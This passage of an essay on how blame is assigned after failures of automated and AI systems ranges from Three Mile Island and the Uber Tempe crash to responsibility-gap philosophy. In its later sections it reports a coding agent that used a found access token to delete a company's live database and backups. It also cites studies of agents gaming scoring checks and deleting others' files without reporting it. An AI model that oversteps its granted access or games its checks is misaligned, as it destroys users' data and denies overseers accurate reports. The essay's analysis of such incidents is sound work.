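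The operators could have left the pumps running, but their instruments misled them. Nothing in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed. They also had to infer the amount of cooling water from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

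Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's report also led with the operators and mentioned only at the end that control rooms "often are poorly designed". The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

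The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. In 2009, while the plane was flying from Brazil to France, ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that data, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually without the software that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

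Elish accepts that the pilots had time to recover and should have known how. But the design of the aircraft made their task harder. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

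French investigators listed training and the system's feedback among the causes of the Air France Flight 447 crash, along with the crew's responses. CNN's report began with pilots who "did not know how to react". It didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the pitot tubes on this type of aircraft. The tubes on the Flight 447 plane had not yet been replaced.

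Three Mile Island fits Elish's definition better than the Air France crash does, because its operators acted on false information. The Air France pilots made a basic mistake, so her argument about them depends on whether automation had left them unprepared. She chose both cases to illustrate the idea and quotes only a few news reports on each. Her paper is good evidence that blame can fall on operators this way, but it can't show how often it does.

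### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never worked out that she was crossing the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, it ignored where she had been before. Uber's engineers had not given it any way to expect a pedestrian to cross outside a crosswalk.

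With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard after that if the crash had become unavoidable. Only Vasquez could have stopped the car. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

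#### Uber's decisions

The NTSB also examined the choices that had left so much to one person. The changes Uber made before it resumed testing in December 2018 show that it had alternatives.

| Before the crash | Consequence in Tempe | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| From autumn 2017, Uber put one operator in each car instead of two | Nobody sat beside Vasquez to watch the road or object to the phone | Two people in each test car |
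| Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid radar interference | The car's factory safety system could not act | Volvo's system stays on |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed video of operators | Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's | A camera triggers an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager | The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, had that job too | A separate safety department |

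Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own braking system active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Uber had switched that system off because of radar interference, which it fixed after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radar. It had also removed the second operator, partly so it could run more cars.

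Uber also had reason to expect that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 doing so, fired nine and retrained the other nine. It usually checked the video only after somebody reported a problem, so it probably missed others.

The NTSB nevertheless voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported. Marc Green, who writes about human factors on the site Visual Expert, argued that the official cause contradicted the agency's own analysis. The NTSB had written that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation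 for failures, and that the better a system works, the more complacent its operator is likely to become.

Green's criticism is fair about the wording. By regulation the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, but "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and the Associated Press later called Vasquez's inattention the "main cause". But the NTSB did not treat her as the whole explanation, since most of the findings in its full investigation concern Uber and the regulators.

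Carl Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, went further in a 2022 article in *Risk Analysis*. He reanalysed the public investigation reports and sorted the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could know) and cultural groups. His analysis makes it hard to describe the crash as one person's lapse. But sorting the sources doesn't show how much each one mattered. A driver's distraction may have contributed more than several of the other sources combined.

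#### The prosecution of Vasquez

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but she would not rule out charges against the safety driver. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether she thought Uber had been careful, or careless but not criminally so. But she recommended more work on the collision video to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

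The case then went back to the local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported her lawyers' argument that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of the lawyers also told the judge that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

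The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But when Uber removed the second operator, it also gave the remaining one the job of recording unusual events on a tablet, which sometimes meant looking away from the road. The tablet's data, however, showed that Vasquez was not using it just before the crash.

Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Because of the settlement and the plea, no jury compared the company's conduct with the driver's.

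### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Florida did make that comparison. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

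McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, for a total of about $243 million. The awards to the estate and Angulo cover only Tesla's third of the losses, which implies that the jury valued the full losses at about $129 million.

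Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) commented that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy might not work with juries. The strategy partly worked, since the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, McGee, but it still held Tesla partly responsible.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside and said that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July 2026.

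#### The arguments on appeal

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. Extra braking could also cause crashes if a car stopped for hazards that weren't there. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the Chamber says no car of that year could have prevented the result.

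The Chamber's point about the accelerator is its best one, particularly against the claim about braking. It is weaker against a limit on where Autopilot works, because that limit would have applied before McGee dropped anything. The driver's recklessness alone doesn't decide the case, although the Chamber blames the crash on "a reckless driver's own misuse". Under one of the Florida tests the Chamber quotes, a product must be safe when used "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and a company that sells a system to do part of the driving can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention.

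Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis, and stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But a manufacturer can also behave badly when the driver deserves most of the blame for a crash, so whether Tesla deserves punishment depends on what Tesla did.

The division of fault could still reduce the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million, while one based on the full $129 million would be $387 million and would leave the $200 million award unchanged. If the court uses Tesla's share, each percentage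 point of blame that the jury assigned to McGee lowers the maximum punitive damages against Tesla.

Sharing the blame also depends on evidence, and the manufacturer may hold most of it. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the moments before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In a statement after the verdict, Tesla objected to "blaming the car" when the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. An operator who admits fault early may not yet know what the company's records contain.

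The Tempe and Key Largo cases ended differently partly because the courts had different questions to answer. A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed a crime, so it could convict Vasquez without deciding anything about Uber. The civil jury in Miami had to divide all the fault between two parties, which meant deciding what Tesla had contributed.

### When the operator really was careless

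Vasquez is an awkward example of a moral crumple zone because Elish defines the term by the operator's limited control, and Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake, a clear view and enough time to react. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB called this "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" but also described long distraction as a typical effect of monitoring automation.

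Both descriptions can be right. Boredom explains why a safety driver's attention drifts, but starting a television show at the beginning of a shift is a choice, and most drivers would know it was dangerous, so Vasquez deserved some blame. The concept is still useful for her case if it refers to the share of blame an operator carries, because she was the only person criminally charged over a crash that several of Uber's decisions had made more likely.

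A practical test is to ask whether another ordinary person in the operator's job would have prevented the accident, and then whether different decisions by the company would have. In Tempe, a more careful driver would probably have stopped the car, and so would Volvo's automatic braking, which suggests both the driver and the company were at fault. At Three Mile Island, a different crew with the same misleading instruments might well have made the same mistake.

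The test can also clear a company. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. Unless further evidence shows that the car's design contributed, blaming the driver is accurate, even though the crash involved automation.

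Elish's example of Google's test cars shows how easy it is to apply the idea without enough evidence. In 2015 Google reported 12 accidents and attributed all of them to human drivers. Ten were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways that the people behind them didn't expect. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare how often the test cars and ordinary cars were hit from behind on the same streets.

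### "Human error" and "the AI did it"

Blaming the operator names a person, but it can leave out the designers' decisions just as an automated framing does. Elish points out that people who say "human error" usually mean the operator's error, not the designer's. A reader wouldn't learn from either "the safety driver wasn't watching" or "the self-driving car killed a pedestrian" that Uber had decided to switch off the car's automatic emergency braking.

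News coverage of the Tempe crash shifted its focus from the car to the operator within days. Early headlines made the car the subject, as in "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona, Where Robots Roam". Attention turned to Vasquez, the operator, after police released video of her looking down and gasping. The video was real evidence, but it showed only what happened inside and in front of the car, not the managers' decision that one operator was enough.

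Elish cites the Therac-25 radiation machine as a case in which the operators escaped blame. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that operators are most at risk of blame soon after a highly publicised accident. Yet the New York Times headline she quotes attributed a patient's death to a "Computer Mistake". That wording was fairer to the technician than "human error" would have been, but it left out the manufacturer.

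Whether a company blames the human or the machine may depend on what it sells. Tesla sells the car, so blaming the driver protects its product, just as blaming "user error" for the cloud outage protected Amazon's coding agent. A company that wants to protect its staff, or avoid questions about how it supervises them, has more reason to blame the machine.

### People who review AI agents

Human review of AI agents could put many more people in Vasquez's position. An agent writes code, changes files or sends messages, and a person approves each action beforehand or checks it afterwards. Amazon added this kind of safeguard after the outage by requiring peer review for access to live systems. A second engineer can catch mistakes, as a second operator might have in Tempe. But the colleague who approved a change could also be blamed if it causes an outage.

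In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. This step gives the driver a chance to check the mirrors, but it also makes the driver the person who decided to change lanes. Whether the step improves safety or mainly shifts blame to the driver depends on whether the driver can realistically spot a mistake.

People are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, according to research the NTSB cites from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial work. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before one of them killed Herzberg. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each will work six hours and forty minutes a day to find one dangerous change every two weeks. If the reviewer also has other work to do, the employer has in effect decided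 that nobody will read most of the changes properly.

A code reviewer can usually stop and think, while Vasquez had only seconds, so it is fairer to hold reviewers responsible, provided their employer gives them enough time. The European Union's AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not limit how many decisions one person may have to check in a day.

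Uber's later changes suggest that reviewers also need safeguards for when their attention lapses. The company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, added a second person to the car and left the automatic brakes on, so that one lapse was less likely to kill anyone. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the brakes would be a limit on its permissions that works even when a reviewer approves something by mistake.

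An employer could also test whether its reviewers have real control by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. If they miss most of the errors, the employer will know before anything goes wrong that the review doesn't work, and will find it hard to blame a reviewer who later misses a real one.

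## Whether a failure can be nobody's decision

It is unfair to blame an operator for a system they barely controlled, but that doesn't mean somebody higher up deserves the blame. Since 2004, philosophers have debated whether learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The more common these responsibility gaps are, the more often "nobody decided this" will accurately describe an AI failure rather than hide a decision that somebody made.

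### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, where responsibility falls on whoever has control. A manufacturer specifies what a product does, and anyone who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use.

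Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour comes from examples and experience and not only from rules that somebody wrote.
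3. The operator often cannot control it either, because the machine works too fast, juggles too many variables or has information that the operator lacks.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things that such machines do.

One of his examples is an office lift that learns from the flow of passengers how to reduce the average wait. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle on the best overall pattern, but could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a better programmer could not have removed them.

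Matthias thinks medical diagnosis and planetary exploration need such machines, and he calls for a new legal and moral way of dealing with the harm rather than an end to their use. There is already a way to deal with some accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society shares the cost.

In one respect, premise 2 is less true of today's chatbots than of Matthias's lifts. He was especially concerned with machines that keep learning in use, so that the machine that causes harm is no longer quite the one the manufacturer tested. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so they can run that exact version thousands of times first. They still can't foresee every instruction, file and message it will receive.

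The first premise is more doubtful, because the argument works only if responsibility requires control over the particular action. Matthias dealt with this difficulty in two footnotes, and much of the case against him consists of giving those footnotes more weight than he did. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". In the other, he admits that a maker can predict errors statistically, but says that a statistic is not "a useful answer to the responsibility question".

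### Weapons, and four kinds of gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in a 2007 essay, "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could pick the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose this target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later survey, treats Sparrow and Matthias as the debate's two main pessimists.

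Sparrow believed that a just war requires somebody to answer for each unlawful killing, so he concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias also thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do, but he believed people could not do without them. Their disagreement matters for AI companies because a company that says nobody could have controlled its product has also given a reason not to release it.

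The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for targets the weapon chose. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks people who have surrendered, and uses it near people who might surrender, has decided to risk those people's lives, even though the weapon picks the targets.

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. The illustrative examples in this table are not theirs.

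| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A lift strands a passenger although its maker and owner took every reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who understand a system well enough to explain their own part in what it did | A doctor follows an AI diagnosis and can't tell the patient why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify a decision to citizens or a court | A benefits office can't say why its software rejected a claim |
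| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Each firm in a supply chain assumes that another has tested the product |

Matthias's argument concerns the culpability gap. Even if he is right that nobody is to blame, a company may still be able to explain what happened, answer a regulator's questions and repair its product, so it has no excuse for silence. The active responsibility gap, in the last row, differs because it exists before any harm occurs and managers can close it by assigning the work to someone.

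*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Not knowing who is responsible is a different problem from nobody being responsible. For example, somebody presumably set up the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, but outsiders couldn't find out who.

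### Tigard's denial

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists and those who hope to bridge the responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. People hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding reasons, judging someone's character or imposing a penalty. Some of these can be adapted to machines. For example, an engineer can examine why a lift went wrong, retrain it or take it out of service.

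This is a good reply to the worry that nobody will correct the machine, but it offers less to the person the machine harmed. Retraining a lift doesn't compensate the executive, and a lift cannot regret anything. Tigard's flexible practice would also have to apply to the people around the machine, which again raises the question of which people are responsible and for what.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older one about reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about when resentment is fitting will find gaps easily, since it makes little sense to resent a lift. Someone who thinks it is mainly about who must explain and repair a failure will usually find a person or an organisation that can. So the two sides may agree on every fact about a failure and still disagree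 about whether there is a gap. When they do, it is more useful to ask what people did before the machine acted.

### Choosing an output and choosing its conditions

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes. People blame the driver anyway, because the driver chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacked control at the moment of harm can be responsible because of an earlier decision. With AI, the earlier decision might be to build a system, release it or connect it to a company's records.

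Blame for a failure can't be traced to an earlier decision if the person who made it could not have foreseen that kind of harm. Tracing also needs limits, because every harm done by a chatbot traces back to someone's decision to build it. If that were enough for blame, a careful developer would be as guilty as a reckless one.

People choose an *output* when they write, order or approve it. They choose *conditions* when they decide how to train a system, what to tell it, what it can access and who checks its work. The employee who typed new instructions about South Africa into Grok came close to choosing its outputs. The OpenAI staff who ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards chose conditions, but nobody there chose the break-in that followed.

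An AI agent's conditions can greatly affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, built on six leading models, to see when they would cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most still copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down.

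The habit also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with no teammates' answers to copy, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that started from an empty record. An engineer who decides what agents can see of one another's work therefore has a large influence on how often they cheat, without choosing any of the cheats. An engineer who makes that decision after reading Vaid's results knows about this influence, but one who made it before anyone had studied the effect may not have.

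Matthias would reply that this engineer still can't predict which agent will cheat, or when. But blame doesn't usually require that kind of prediction. If a manufacturer knows that one in a thousand of its brakes will fail, and a cheap repair exists, it is at fault for selling the brakes even though it can't tell which drivers will crash.

However, taking a known risk isn't always wrong. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its designers made missed tumours very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They knew some healthy people would get a frightening diagnosis, but they may well have made the right choice. It is therefore useful to ask whether the people who set the conditions could foresee that type of harm, whether they had a reasonable alternative, and whether the benefits justified the risk.

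This leaves a smaller gap than the one Matthias described, made up of harms of a type nobody could have foreseen and harms that result from reasonable risks. The first group shrinks as people learn. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code could fairly say they had not expected it to turn malicious, but a developer who did the same thing today could no longer say that.

### PocketOS

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

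By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them.

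Crane's title frames the deletion as automated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, does the same by referring to the agent's "autonomous decision". This framing accurately describes the output, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but not the conditions under which it happened.

| Condition | Who set it | What they knew or could have known |
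|---|---|---|
| Written rules | PocketOS wrote rules for its project, and Cursor wrote general instructions for the agent | In December 2025 a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced a different restriction |
| Access | PocketOS made the token to manage web addresses and kept it where the agent could find it. Railway gave every such token full powers | Crane says that he did not know about the full powers and that Railway gave no warning. Railway's users had asked for narrower tokens for years |
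| Confirmation | Railway's system deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm | Railway's chief executive told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" |
| Backups | Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and PocketOS relied on them | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |

Nearly all of this comes from Crane, who was angry and had contacted lawyers, so Cursor and Railway might dispute parts of it. His list of causes, "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", does not include his own company. Many readers thought it should. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its headline from one reader's comment that the failure was entirely "this guy's" fault.

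Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to "a decision to give an artificial intelligence agent access to production code". That wording brings a human decision back into the explanation, but makes it sound more deliberate than it does in Crane's account. He describes setting the agent to work on a test copy and leaving a powerful key within its reach, which is a failure to notice the risk rather than a choice to take it.

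PocketOS has the weakest excuse on the backups. Railway had published the limitation, and Crane writes that some of his customers cannot operate without his software, so three months was a long time to go without a separate copy. Railway had more control over the token and the missing confirmation step than PocketOS did, and knew more about them. Even if the other company was careless, PocketOS could have limited the loss with a separate backup, and Railway might have prevented the deletion with a confirmation step. Each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the disaster, but that does not excuse its own failure.

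Cursor and Anthropic are harder to judge. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, which gave customers a reason to rely on them. Anthropic trained a model that took a drastic step without asking, but Crane's post contains no evidence about how often the model does this or what Anthropic could have done to prevent it.

Anyone in the business of coding agents could have foreseen an accident like the PocketOS deletion. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent had deleted users' files. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, 622 of which involve destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and some date from after the PocketOS deletion. They can't show how common such deletions are, but they do show that this type of accident was familiar.

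#### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. He presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", but it is weak evidence, because a language model asked about its conduct generates a plausible answer that may not match what caused the conduct. The rule the agent quotes doesn't cover the deletion either. It forbids destructive "git commands", which are commands to a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't one of them.

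The confession also looks like accountability without providing it. Someone asked the agent for an explanation and got one, including an admission of guilt, but nobody could penalize the agent or make it repay anything. Crane draws a better lesson further down, where he calls instructions to a model "advisory, not enforcing". People chose to rely on a rule that the agent could ignore when they could have chosen a technical control that it couldn't.

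### Meta's chatbot guidelines

With PocketOS, nobody had approved the output. With Meta, outputs that looked like accidents turned out to have had approval in writing.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behavior for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots. One passage allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Another allowed false statements about real people as long as the chatbot added that they were untrue. According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

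Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. "Erroneous" suggests a slip that nobody caught, which is an odd way to describe rules that several departments had reviewed. Perhaps no reviewer read them closely, which can easily happen in a document that long. In that case, the approval process failed, and Meta's managers were responsible for that process.

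A parent who saw such a conversation on a child's phone would probably assume that the chatbot had malfunctioned. Reporters might have written that it "went off the rails", and without the document nobody outside Meta could have shown otherwise. The words on the screen look the same whether a company permitted them, failed to prevent them or could not have foreseen them, and only internal records held by the company can show which is true.

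The document set the limits of what was acceptable and noted that the permitted outputs were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, so it doesn't show that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with children. Nor does it prove that the passage caused any particular conversation, because a chatbot might have produced similar text without a policy. Meta's staff did something between choosing an output and choosing its conditions. Nobody wrote the sentences that a child received, but staff had considered sentences of that kind and allowed them. Their position is much worse than Crane's, since the knowledge condition is hardly in doubt. The rule described the harm, so the reviewers did not have to predict it from statistics.

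### How far developers shape an agent's cheating

Few companies' internal rules become public, but outsiders can give the same tasks to many models and see how much the results depend on which company made the model. The security company Gray Swan did this for cheating and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gave agents built on 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated.

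*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

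| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), so small differences in the ranking mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 4 and 63 per cent. OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face intrusion showed that changing the same model's surroundings matters greatly. Gray Swan gave different models the same tasks and found that the choice of model matters greatly too.

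Google's models appear near both ends of the table, and Anthropic's newer model cheated less than a third as often as its older one. A company's general attitude to safety can't explain differences between its own models. Those differences must come from how it built each one, whether through the training data, the scoring, the model's size or the time spent looking for loopholes. Developers can therefore change how often their models cheat, and a developer with a high rate will struggle to argue that nobody could have done better.

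But the spread does not show that anyone at Google or xAI intended their agents to cheat. Training can reward cheating by accident, as it did with the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Models also differ in ability. A weak one may cheat because it can't do the task honestly, and a strong one may find loopholes that a weak one would miss. Developers also have little to gain from agents that customers can't trust. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also looked for cheating in its evaluations and found some, although it had not specifically prompted any model to cheat.

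For the same reasons, a low rate doesn't prove good intentions. A developer might have trained its model on similar scenarios, although Gray Swan keeps its test items secret to make that harder. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

What the figures change is how much a developer can claim not to have known. Suppose that an agent cheats in a fraction *p* of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one cheat in *n* runs is then

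1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the best model in the table, *p* is 0.008. The chance of at least one cheat is about 55 per cent in 100 runs, and the chance of no cheats in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 3,000. In 1,000 runs, a company should expect about eight cheats from this model and about 628 from the worst. Real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, so actual numbers could be much lower.

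This is the kind of statistical knowledge that Matthias set aside. A company can't use it to predict which of the 1,000 runs will go wrong, and "nobody chose this" remains true of any one of them. But the company does know that some will go wrong, in time to restrict the agent's permissions, arrange checks or pick another model. Whether it is reckless to release an agent with a known failure rate depends on the use. Eight cheats in 1,000 runs may be tolerable when the agent drafts summaries that somebody reads, but intolerable when it can delete customers' records.

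A developer may also have to expect misconduct worse than the cheating that was measured. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later engaged in more serious misconduct. A developer who sees cheating in training and continues anyway has less excuse for being surprised by such misconduct.

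### When no individual is at fault

There remain some failures in which everyone acted reasonably, or in which the people who knew about the problem were not the people who could act on it. Philosophers have proposed three ways of dealing with these.

#### Holding the firm responsible

A company can have knowledge and control that no single employee has. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May 2026 and a separate group of leaders resumed the tests in July, but the company had both the information and the authority. It also wrote the procedures that separated the two, and it can rewrite them. If a company can make plans, hold property and keep promises, it is also reasonable to blame it when its procedures fail.

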